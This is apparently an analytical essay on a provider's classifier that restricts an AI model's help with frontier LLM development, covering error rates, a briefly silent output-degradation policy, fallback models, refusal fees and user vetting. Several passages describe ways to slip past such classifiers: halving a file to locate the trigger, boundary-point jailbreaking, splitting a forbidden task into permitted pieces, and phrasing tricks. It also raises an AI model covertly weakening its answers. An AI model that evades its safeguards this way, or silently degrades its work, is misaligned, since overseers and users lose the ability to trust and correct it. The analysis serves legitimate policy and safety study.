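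The same article reports that Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, had about 8% of its tasks fall back to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, the figure was about 35%, again because of science questions. Averaging over many subjects hid the effect. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. An estimate of 0.03% of all traffic could similarly hide a large effect on machine learning engineers.

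For AI development, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. According to the post, almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether the hidden limit would affect their work. Now that users can see the fallback, they can report mistakes, and the post credits such reports with improving Anthropic's earlier classifiers. But these reports can reveal only wrong flags, because a rival laboratory that gets the help it wanted has no reason to complain.

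### How Anthropic narrowed the biology check

A provider can improve a check after launch, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The launch version had a deliberately wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless but close to risky ones.

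To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the revised constitution to generate new training data, retrained the classifier, and verified that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

The 85% reduction gives a rough idea of the launch version's precision. Of every 100 earlier fallbacks, the new classifier would keep about 15. If it dropped only requests that Anthropic was happy to allow, then at most 15 of the 100 were ones the company wanted to block. But Anthropic didn't publish the new classifier's recall, so some of the reduction could have come from missing a larger share of risky requests.

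Raising the cut-off reduces wrong flags but increases misses, whereas better training data can reduce both. The same method could work for AI development if engineers described ordinary tasks that resemble restricted ones, such as removing duplicates from hospital notes. It would work less well where only the user differs, as with the rival laboratory's question about a data loader.

### A test that would settle it

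*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, shows why a test needs both restricted and ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 54.5% of the harmful queries and 74.8% of the harmless ones, so it refused harmless queries more often than harmful ones. A test with only harmful queries could have made it look moderately cautious. GPT-5.4 refused 26% of the harmless queries.

For AI development, the best material would be matched pairs of tasks with nearly the same code. For example, the agent might remove duplicates from hospital notes in one task and from web pages for a pretraining run in the other. In another pair, it might repair a scheduler for a film studio and one for a laboratory's training cluster. The two tasks in each pair should differ only in the facts the rule depends on, and those facts should appear where an agent would normally find them, such as settings files and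 logs.

Pairing each restricted task with an ordinary task on the same subject shows what the classifier responds to. Suppose it flags the restricted task in 80 of 100 pairs. If it also flags the ordinary task in 60 of them, it is mostly responding to the subject, but if it flags the ordinary task in only one, it can distinguish the two uses.

Experts would have to label the tasks without seeing the classifier's decisions. They should include engineers from ordinary companies as well as AI laboratories, since someone who has only worked on language models may not know how many people in other fields need a cluster scheduler. Each task should get two labels, one based on the provider's published list and one based on whether the task actually serves frontier development. The two labels would often differ for the university's work, and the results should show such cases separately instead of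 averaging them with the rest.

The test should include single requests, whole sessions, and projects deliberately split into parts. According to the system card, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. In ten sessions, its testers got useful pieces of a forbidden task by dividing it into requests that the rules allowed. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. Fable never saw the target or the overall goal. The same classifiers had reached the top score on openly harmful examples, so classifiers with high recall on those examples can still miss tasks divided this way.

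The number of tasks needed depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the check wrongly flags fewer than 1% of legitimate machine learning tasks, testers would need to run it on about 300 such tasks with no false flags. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Estimating recall, the share of restricted tasks the check catches, takes fewer tasks. If the check catches 80 of 100 restricted tasks, its true recall is probably between 72% and 88%.

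An outside body should run the test, because the provider has an interest in the result and also decides what counts as an error. Much of this is already practical, since the category labels on blocked requests would let testers separate flags for AI development from flags for biology. Testers would have to repeat the test periodically, because a provider can change a classifier without changing the model.

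Testers would also need the provider's cooperation. Sending hundreds of restricted requests could get their account closed, and Anthropic keeps Fable prompts for 30 days by default. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it didn't want Anthropic to retain its private questions. Testers would need an exemption from the retention policy or a new set of tasks for each test.

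As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of Anthropic's check on AI development, or even a smaller one. Anthropic could publish an estimate of the check's precision by having experts review a few hundred flagged sessions. Recall is much harder to measure from real traffic, because if a million sessions included 100 restricted ones, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

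## Deciding what happens to a flagged request

The harm from a classifier's mistakes depends on what the provider does with a flagged request. If a wrong flag moves the hospital's agent to a slightly weaker model, the duplicate finder will probably still work. If it stops the agent partway, someone has to finish the job another way. The provider's response also determines how much the rival laboratory loses when a flag is right, and how easily its engineers can learn to avoid future flags.

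### The possible responses

| Response | What a restricted user still gets | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What someone probing the check learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing from this provider | The answer, and perhaps the whole job | Which requests set off the check |
| Fall back openly to a weaker model | The weaker model's help | The difference between the two models | Which requests set off the check |
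| Reduce quality silently | Weakened help | Quality, plus time spent on bad answers with no explanation | Little, unless the drop is large |
| Slow the work or charge for it | Full help, later or at a higher price | Time or money | Which requests set off the check, if the delay or charge is noticeable |
| Log for review | Full help until the provider acts | Some privacy | Nothing until the provider acts |

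Delaying answers to flagged requests tends to hurt ordinary programmers more than the AI laboratories the delay is meant for. If each flagged answer takes ten extra minutes, a laboratory running fifty agents can have the others work on different tickets, while a bank programmer with one agent has to wait.

Logging suits work whose harm builds up gradually. One repaired data loader does little for a rival's training run, so the provider could let the request through, review the whole account later and close it if necessary. The drawback is that the provider has to store users' prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic usually keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, but keeps them for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule.

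A provider can combine these responses, and Anthropic has tried most of them on frontier LLM development since June 2026.

### The reason Anthropic gave in February

The stated reason for the limit goes back to a short passage on "acceleration dynamics" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The passage describes three ways the company might help other developers build powerful models sooner. First, those developers might distill Claude. Second, they might obtain Anthropic's ideas through leaks, or work out from its models how to improve their own. Third, Anthropic's commercial success might attract investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power might lead suppliers to build more. Even if Anthropic made its own models safe, it could be speeding up developers whose models posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

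None of the three is a customer using Claude to debug a training program. The passage proposes only more work against distillation as a countermeasure, and Anthropic was unsure whether faster AI development was harmful. The February report therefore gives a reason for concern about rivals but no argument for this limit.

Anthropic supplied the missing step in the June system card, where it justified the limit by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Its internal measures give this some support, showing that AI assistance sped up the company's work meaningfully, though by well under a factor of two, and mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. If rivals would benefit in the same way, engineering tasks are the right ones to restrict.

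The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic judged the model too weak to cross its threshold for dangerous research automation, yet strong enough to keep away from competitors' research. The two judgments are compatible, because a research speed-up can be too small to cross the threshold and still be worth withholding. But this limit addresses a much weaker kind of danger than the limits on biology and hacking do.

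### The silent limit

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. In the launch post, it warned that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. It listed three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a request was flagged in any of these, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would be told.

The limit on frontier LLM development was missing from that list. Anthropic described it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, in a passage it has since replaced. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* preserves the original wording, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead reduce the model's effectiveness through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient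 fine-tuning".

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal values as it runs, to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters, which the provider can switch on for flagged requests while leaving the main model unchanged. With all three methods, the user gets an answer that looks normal.

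Anthropic expected the changes to have little effect outside frontier LLM development and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Weakening a model so selectively was evidently hard, since Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model. The version it launched didn't increase those signs of distress.

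Press coverage has confused some of these details. This safeguard is easy to mistake for the one on distillation because both are aimed at rival developers, but the distillation safeguard had a visible fallback from the first day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the silent limit switched users to a less capable model, but that describes the limit's replacement.

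### Objections and reversal

AI researchers noticed the passage within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken machine learning help without telling the user. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users also worried that they had paid for answers that weren't what they expected.

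Some of the criticism concerned uses outside the stated scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would turn away people working on AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease (both remarks quoted in Goldman). Neither subject is close to Anthropic's examples, but a medical team that trained a large model across many machines might well have triggered the check, and the team couldn't have found out because the limit was silent.

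According to Understanding AI, Anthropic backed down late on June 10, a day after the release. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. On June 11, Anthropic issued a revised system card with a new description of the safeguard.

Under the revised version, Anthropic's own apps pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. On the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the request fails by default and the software receives a reason. Programmers can then retry with another model or turn on automatic fallback. Anthropic also asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in its coding agent, a thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests.

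Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, credited the company with moving quickly but wrote in Interconnects that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Why silence makes a check harder to probe

Anthropic had chosen a silent check because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be broader. Suppose one line in a 1,000-line file triggers the check. An engineer can send half of the file, see whether it gets through, and keep halving the suspicious part, which finds the line within ten requests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Automated attacks use the same kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute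 that repeatedly alters a prompt according to whether a classifier flagged the last version. To resist such probing, a provider has to flag similar wordings too, which catches more legitimate requests.

If the limit is silent, the engineer has to judge from the quality of the answers whether it was applied. Suppose Fable normally solves 60% of a set of tasks and the weakened version solves 50%. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two apart takes nearly 400 attempts with each, so repeating the comparison for every halving of the file would take thousands. But if the success rate drops from 80% to 40%, about 20 attempts with each are enough. Silence therefore hides a mild limit much better than a severe one, but a mild limit also withholds less from the rival.

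Readers of the post disagreed about how well this would work against a capable opponent. One expected Chinese laboratories to recognize the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another doubted that recognizing them would be easy for anyone who had never seen the model's full ability in AI research. A rival could also give the same ticket to Opus 4.8, and would have good reason to be suspicious if the cheaper model did better.

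The post raises the question of why, if silent limits resist probing better, Anthropic didn't use them for hacking, where a miss could do more damage. Anthropic's statement suggests that silence was a shortcut to an earlier launch, because making a visible check robust takes time and the company wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Anthropic had already run visible classifiers for some other dangers on earlier models.

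### What silence costs other users

People can report a mistaken flag only if they know about it. One commenter on the post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking a paper's mathematics and found the answers so good that only the notice revealed the switch. Without the notice, Anthropic would never have heard about that flag. Another concern in the post is that a hidden limit could grow in scope without outsiders noticing, because they couldn't tell a wider limit from an ordinary decline in the model.

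A silent limit could do even more damage to research. Suppose the university in case D compares two ways of training its small model, and a silent limit weakens the agent's code for one of them. The team might conclude that the method is worse and publish that result. Failed experiments already have two common explanations, a bad idea and a bug, and a silent limit adds a third that the team can't test for. Silent limits also affect people the check never flags. Safety researchers were hesitating to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether the limit covered their work.

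The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* uses hypothetical numbers to argue that a silent limit on 0.03% of queries is much worse than a visible downgrade on 0.3% if the silent limit leaves users worrying about 3% of queries. The reasoning seems right for this kind of work, because someone who gets a visible downgrade can still use the answer and knows what produced it.

Limiting Claude's help without telling the user also makes a misaligned model harder to detect. Anthropic's June system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude model might undermine research at other AI developers. If engineers at one of those companies caught Claude doing subtly poor work on their training code, that would normally be a warning worth investigating, but under a silent limit, the poor work could also be a result of Anthropic's policy.

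The same review argues, in partial defense, that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for instance to keep a model from writing sexual or violent material. But a reader can usually tell that a story is tame, whereas a data loader that drops one batch in a thousand looks like any other.

### After the limit became visible

In June, Anthropic warned that a visible limit would cause more false positives, but by September it was reporting few for this category. If that report is accurate, the loss of accuracy it had given as its reason for keeping the limit hidden was small or temporary, unless the check now misses more restricted work.

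Some probing did follow. One user joked that Fable would help with research on how models work inside as long as roughly every sixth word was about safety and the request never said anything would "improve". If that wording worked for a harmless project, it could also work for a rival's.

A visible refusal gives information to anyone probing the safeguards, so Anthropic now charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, in order "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic’s safeguards at scale". As of September, the charge applied to refusals involving frontier LLM development, biology, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, but not cybersecurity.

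The amounts are small for the people Anthropic most wants to stop. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so a 2,000-token probe costs two cents and 10,000 of them cost $200, which a company that can afford to train a frontier model wouldn't notice. But the bank's agent might have read 100,000 tokens of project files by the time the check fires. That refusal costs $1, or perhaps a tenth of that if the system has stored most of the text from earlier steps. A legitimate user can therefore pay more per flag than someone probing on purpose, who can keep the prompts short.

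The user then pays for the weaker model's answer as well. If the software uses automatic fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the user from paying for repeated refusals, but one wrong flag can affect the rest of a job. Refunding people who win an appeal would remove most of the unfairness and give Anthropic a reason to keep the check accurate.

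### How much the weaker model gives away

If a flagged request falls back to another model, the rival loses only the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic published results for both in June, along with some for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first three tests in the table below measure programming. In the last, a model speeds up a program that trains a small language model.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
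|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Speed-up of language model training | 69.6× (Mythos 5) | 32.6× | Not reported |

Opus 4.8 trails Fable by a wide margin on the hardest programming tasks but only slightly on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench gap is artificially narrow because Opus finished about a fifth of Fable's trials after safety refusals.

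The training test is the closest to the restricted work. If the original program took 100 hours, Mythos 5's version would take about 1.4 hours and Opus 4.8's about 3.1. Anthropic equates even a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of skilled human work, so the fallback provides nearly all of the benefit for anyone starting from slow code. A frontier laboratory's code is already fast, but the laboratory would care a great deal about another twofold speed-up if gains on a small model carried over to a large one.

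The Opus 4.8 result probably also understates what a determined user could get. Anthropic found that the model's best attempts came close to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which averaged 50.7×. It also found that the model usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, and an engineer could tell it to keep going.

A rival that Anthropic refused in June could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead, so it would have lost only whatever advantage Opus 4.8 had over that model. As long as competitors sell strong agents without a similar limit, falling back instead of refusing gives rivals little extra help and spares wrongly flagged users a good deal of trouble.

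The fallback can also let through part of the stronger model's work. If the check stops an answer partway while the software is displaying text as it arrives, the user keeps the opening Fable wrote, which often contains the plan, and the weaker model continues from there.

The fallback model also improves over time. Anthropic's June card specifies the most recent Opus model, and by August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5. If flagged AI work follows the same rule, the limit only delays access to a given level of ability until Anthropic builds it into an Opus model. Permanently tying the fallback to an old model would deny rivals more each year, but every wrong flag would also do more harm.

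### Safety and commercial interest

A limit that keeps rivals from using the best coding agent for their training systems is obviously convenient for the company that sells it. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety has been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", and WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) quotes his remark that the policy could interest antitrust enforcers. In the same article, Will Brown of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect says Anthropic seemed to be starting to "pull the ladder up behind them".

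Lambert was suspicious because AI research had no visible classifier, and he asked why not if it was a safety concern like biology. Anthropic addressed that point by adding one. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI proposed reversing the limit, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else could. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would hold back the frontier only until another company caught up.

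In its reply, Anthropic added a reason its February report had barely mentioned. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding it by "optimizing chips developed by those adversaries". The company also said that bans on building competing models are standard in the industry. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic clarified that foreign adversaries were the main target, since contract terms and account bans barely affect them. The review considers the commercial motive legitimate too, but criticizes Anthropic for presenting the limit purely as a safety measure.

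The national security reason may explain why Anthropic's autumn list of restricted tasks mentions kernels for "certain non-standard chips", if those are mainly Chinese chips. But it doesn't justify limiting an American or European laboratory.

The limit's design is mixed evidence about Anthropic's motive. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without matching safeguards, but nothing it has published suggests that it treats careful developers differently from careless ones. A commercial motive would explain equal treatment, and so would the difficulty of judging a company's safety practices from its code. However, Anthropic's contract forbids all competing products, and a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to confine the limit to frontier models or to keep selling Opus to the same customers.

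The commercial benefit is real, whatever the motive. In November, Willison quoted a passage, evidently from Anthropic, that describes "compute multipliers" (improvements that get more out of the same chips) as a competitive advantage "that's hard to replicate". Faster kernels and better training infrastructure are typical examples, and both are on the autumn list. A company in this position might sincerely believe in the safety case and still draw the line too broadly, which is a good reason to have outsiders examine whom the check flags.

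### Which models have the limit

Anthropic has confirmed that the limit applies to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but it is unclear whether it applies to Fable 5.2. Its guide for programmers lists four other models whose classifiers can decline requests: Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The company sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, and the guide doesn't specify which models the frontier LLM category covers. An Opus model that serves as the fallback presumably has no such check, or a looser one, because otherwise it would refuse the requests that Fable passes to it.

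The evidence on OpenAI and Google is more limited. Both contractually prohibit using their services to develop competing models, but that doesn't show that either blocks anything automatically. Lambert wrote in June that safety features had never before changed access to frontier models in this way, which suggests that neither company was known to have a comparable limit at the time. Either could still have had an undisclosed one. The public learned of Anthropic's silent limit only because Anthropic disclosed it, and a competitor that weakened its answers without saying so would be hard to catch.

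## Vetting users instead of judging requests

A provider that checks requests has to infer who is asking from what they ask. It can also find out who its users are, have them state what they will do, and relax the checks for those it trusts. The rival laboratory's engineers can leave the project's name out of a ticket, but they have to name a company when they apply for special access.

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users in cybersecurity and biology, where the same request can serve very different purposes. In its August post on Fable's biology checks, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A classifier would have trouble distinguishing that project from a poisoner's, but knowing the applicant's employer might be enough to tell them apart.

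The practice predates the current programs. By May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after its staff examined their organizations' legitimacy, record of following the rules and information security.

### From application to withdrawal

Vetting starts with confirming who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security professionals do work that Claude's classifiers would normally block. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number.

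A registration number doesn't show who could put pressure on an organization. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and the risk that someone diverts the capability or forces the applicant to share access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

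Applicants then describe their work. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the institution's mission, and the customer may use the access only for activities in its approved application. A vaccine institute that starts other work therefore breaks its contract, even if each request looks innocent. Anthropic distinguishes security work on a company's own systems from work for that company's customers, and requires another approval for each service the company sells.

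Approved customers must meet security conditions, because anyone who steals a trusted account also gets its privileges. At the lowest level, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login and has customers replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. Higher levels add background checks and company-controlled devices. The customer's administrator then decides which staff get access. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a grant covers only the workspaces (separate areas of the company's account) that the administrator selects.

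Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic stores participants' data unless they are exempt, and people review the automated safety flags by default. OpenAI's biology customers must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Both companies can also withdraw access at their discretion. As a milder measure, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model.

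### Who qualifies in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic's cybersecurity program opened in April 2026 with one level of access and has had three since October:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
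| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so verification mostly removes safeguards from a model the customer could already buy. Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It works with the US government to review each application for Specialized Access.

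To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can point to an accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw. A company's own testing team must show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

There is little public data on how well the vetting works. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, but that is one early applicant. In July, Anthropic expected to mistakenly reject some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it accepts. The closest figures are for Project Glasswing, the invitation-only scheme whose members are moving into the Specialized tier. It began with a few dozen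 organizations, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reports that on April 30, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders.

Access for biologists took longer. In August, Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a program it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's biology program covers its mainline models. Organizations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology.

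### The missing route for AI research

Anthropic doesn't appear to offer a comparable program for AI research. Its product page for Fable 5.2 and the sign-up page *Claude Mythos access* mention verification only for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists frontier LLM development among the blocked subjects, but it mentions plans to open up access only for cyberdefense and biology research. Joining the cybersecurity program wouldn't help AI researchers, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

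If the check flags the university in case D, its researchers can therefore report a mistake or use a weaker model, but they can't apply for approval in advance. Anthropic's contract allows it to approve otherwise prohibited uses, so a large customer could perhaps negotiate an exemption, but a small laboratory has no obvious place to ask for one.

A vetting program could make the check more accurate. In the earlier example with 100 restricted sessions in a million, the check flagged 80 sessions correctly and 220 wrongly, a precision of 27%. Suppose the organizations whose sessions drew three quarters of the wrong flags are verified, and the provider exempts them from the check. If none of them does restricted work, 55 wrong flags remain, and precision rises to 80/135, or 59%.

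That result depends on the second assumption. If verified organizations also account for half of the restricted sessions, the check correctly flags only 40 of them. Precision still improves to 42%, but recall falls from 80% to 40%. A program's value therefore depends on how well the provider can keep frontier developers out of it, which is harder than keeping criminals out of a program for security testers.

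### Why trust is harder to establish

An attacker and a defender are usually different people. A hospital's security team has no reason to break into other hospitals, so once a provider has confirmed that the applicants work there, it knows most of what it needs to. Both companies also ask about insider controls because there are exceptions, such as dishonest employees.

AI research and ordinary software engineering often happen at the same company. A large technology firm may run a search engine, rent out computers and train a frontier model. In the same week, its engineers might use a coding agent on the payroll system and on a pretraining run. A provider that vets the firm instead of judging each request must either help with both or refuse both.

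Separate workspaces could solve part of this problem, with an unrestricted one for the payroll team and a restricted one for the pretraining team. But teams at large firms share code. The same data loader may feed the firm's advertising system and its language model, so an engineer in the advertising workspace can fix it for both, perhaps without knowing that the language model team uses it. The provider would also be relying on the firm to put staff in the right workspaces.

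AI research has no good equivalent of the authorization that makes a security test legitimate. A tester breaks into someone else's system, and the owner can sign a letter permitting it. A company that trains a model on its own chips needs nobody's permission, so it has no such letter to show.

Another difficulty is that credentials are less reassuring in AI than in security. Certificates and published findings make a security researcher safer to approve than a stranger, but a strong publication record, experienced engineers and thousands of GPUs are signs that an AI applicant could build a frontier model. The provider needs evidence that the applicant is *not* building one. Cloud bills or an inventory of chips would help somewhat, since nobody can train a frontier model on eight GPUs, but many applicants would hesitate to show these to an AI company that might be competing with them.

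In one respect, vetting suits AI research better than it suits biology. Because the harm in AI research builds up gradually, a provider could admit people on fairly modest evidence, watch what they do, and withdraw access from those who break their promises.

### Banning by ownership

The simplest form of vetting excludes a whole group without reviewing applications. Anthropic already banned sales to countries such as China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. The rule covers any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in one of those countries. If a Beijing firm owns all of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a London start-up, the start-up can't use Claude.

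A rule like this is fairly easy to apply to honest companies, because ownership is often on record and changes slowly. But ownership is a poor guide to whether a company is developing frontier AI. The rule would block the London start-up, which might make accounting software, and allow a rival laboratory with American or French owners. It makes more sense if the aim is to keep capabilities from a particular government, which is closer to the national security reason Anthropic gave for its limit in June.

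Vetting also does little against people who lie. Anthropic's rules already excluded the three Chinese companies it accused of distilling Claude, but Anthropic still needed monitoring to catch them.

### The June 2026 order

On Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a blunt form of exclusion by identity, and HSF Kramer describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

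The order arose from cybersecurity concerns, not from an effort to limit AI research. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get information about security vulnerabilities from Anthropic's AI, and the government treated this as evidence that people could bypass the safeguards. According to *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic disagreed that a narrow potential bypass justified recalling the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the findings, said the researchers had asked for things that defenders need.

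The order applied to people outside the US and to foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic employees. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Its access controls couldn't distinguish US citizens from other users, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US hospital with only American staff also lost access.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of approved users, which Anthropic describes as US organizations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 18 days. In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply more selectively with any future controls.

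The episode shows that vetting users at short notice depends on what a provider has already recorded. An account typically comes with an email address and a payment card, and a business account may cover staff of a dozen nationalities. No provider could collect and check all their passports in 90 minutes. A provider that wanted to exclude frontier developers at short notice would have a similar problem, because providers don't usually record what their customers train.

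Better records would have made the order less disruptive but would not have helped to identify AI research. Even a nationality check that worked would have cut off a Canadian programmer at an American bank and let an American at a rival laboratory keep access. Legal software is ordinary engineering under any of the definitions considered earlier, yet the legal technology company Legion sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access, which it said significantly harmed the business.

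Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such orders could lead laboratories to keep more models to themselves and be less willing to tell the government about weaknesses. A vetting program has to create the opposite incentive, because it needs applicants to volunteer awkward facts.

### Three of the test cases

Suppose a provider sets up a program for AI research similar to the cybersecurity one. Applicants prove their identity and ownership, describe their work, and promise not to help with any training run above the invented threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The provider turns off its AI development check for those it approves and leaves it on for everyone else. It keeps the approved users' sessions for review and withdraws their access if they break the promise.

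**The cloud firm (case C)** can easily prove who it is, but the promise is harder to make because its customers decide what the 5,000 GPUs are for. If the provider requires the firm to vouch for every customer, an honest firm may have to decline and be wrongly excluded. If the provider asks nothing about customers, a laboratory that rents the whole cluster benefits from the improved scheduler without ever applying.

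The provider could avoid most of this by asking a narrower question. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer with 1,000 GPUs would need about eleven months to reach the threshold, so the provider could ask only about customers renting more than 1,000. A cluster of 5,000 could serve at most four such customers at once. The firm would probably know them well, although it might have promised them confidentiality.

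Vetting works best for applicants like the university (case D). Its run is about 80,000 times below the threshold, its address is public, and a two-week wait does little harm to a year-long project. Anthropic already verifies the heads of academic laboratories for a research plan and lets them add their own researchers, so the paperwork could be light.

People who do the same research without an institution would fare worse. A self-taught researcher or an informal group of volunteers has no mission statement or registration number. The cybersecurity program admits individuals only to its lowest tier, and some routes exclude them. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, a user learns that the tool offers verification to enterprise teams but not to individual plans. An ownership or nationality rule would also exclude some members of the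 university's team.

The provider could also wrongly keep the university in the program. If the researchers start a company using the same code, the approval should end, but their daily requests might not change. A yearly renewal would reveal the company if the founders answered honestly.

**The rival laboratory (case F)** would fail the vetting if it applied truthfully, and might also lose its ordinary accounts, so it has no reason to apply. Its engineers keep sending small tickets from ordinary accounts, and the check flags few of them, so they would gain little from the exemption. If they want it anyway, they can hire a contractor with a real office, real programmers and a truthful registration. The contractor would be breaking its promise, but the provider would have to discover this from the work, which is the detection problem that vetting was supposed to avoid.

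A voluntary program therefore mainly reduces mistakes about legitimate users. To hinder the rival laboratory, the provider would have to verify customers who haven't applied. Vetting every customer's purpose would take a lot of work, but a provider could start with the biggest spenders, such as accounts that spend over $10,000 a month. At the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, about $600 a day, a laboratory with 200 researchers would spend around $2.6 million in a month of 22 working days. To stay below the limit, it would have to spread its work over at least 264 accounts. This would inconvenience its engineers, and the provider could look for code shared between the accounts, but 264 is only about a hundredth of the 24,000 accounts used in the distillation campaigns.

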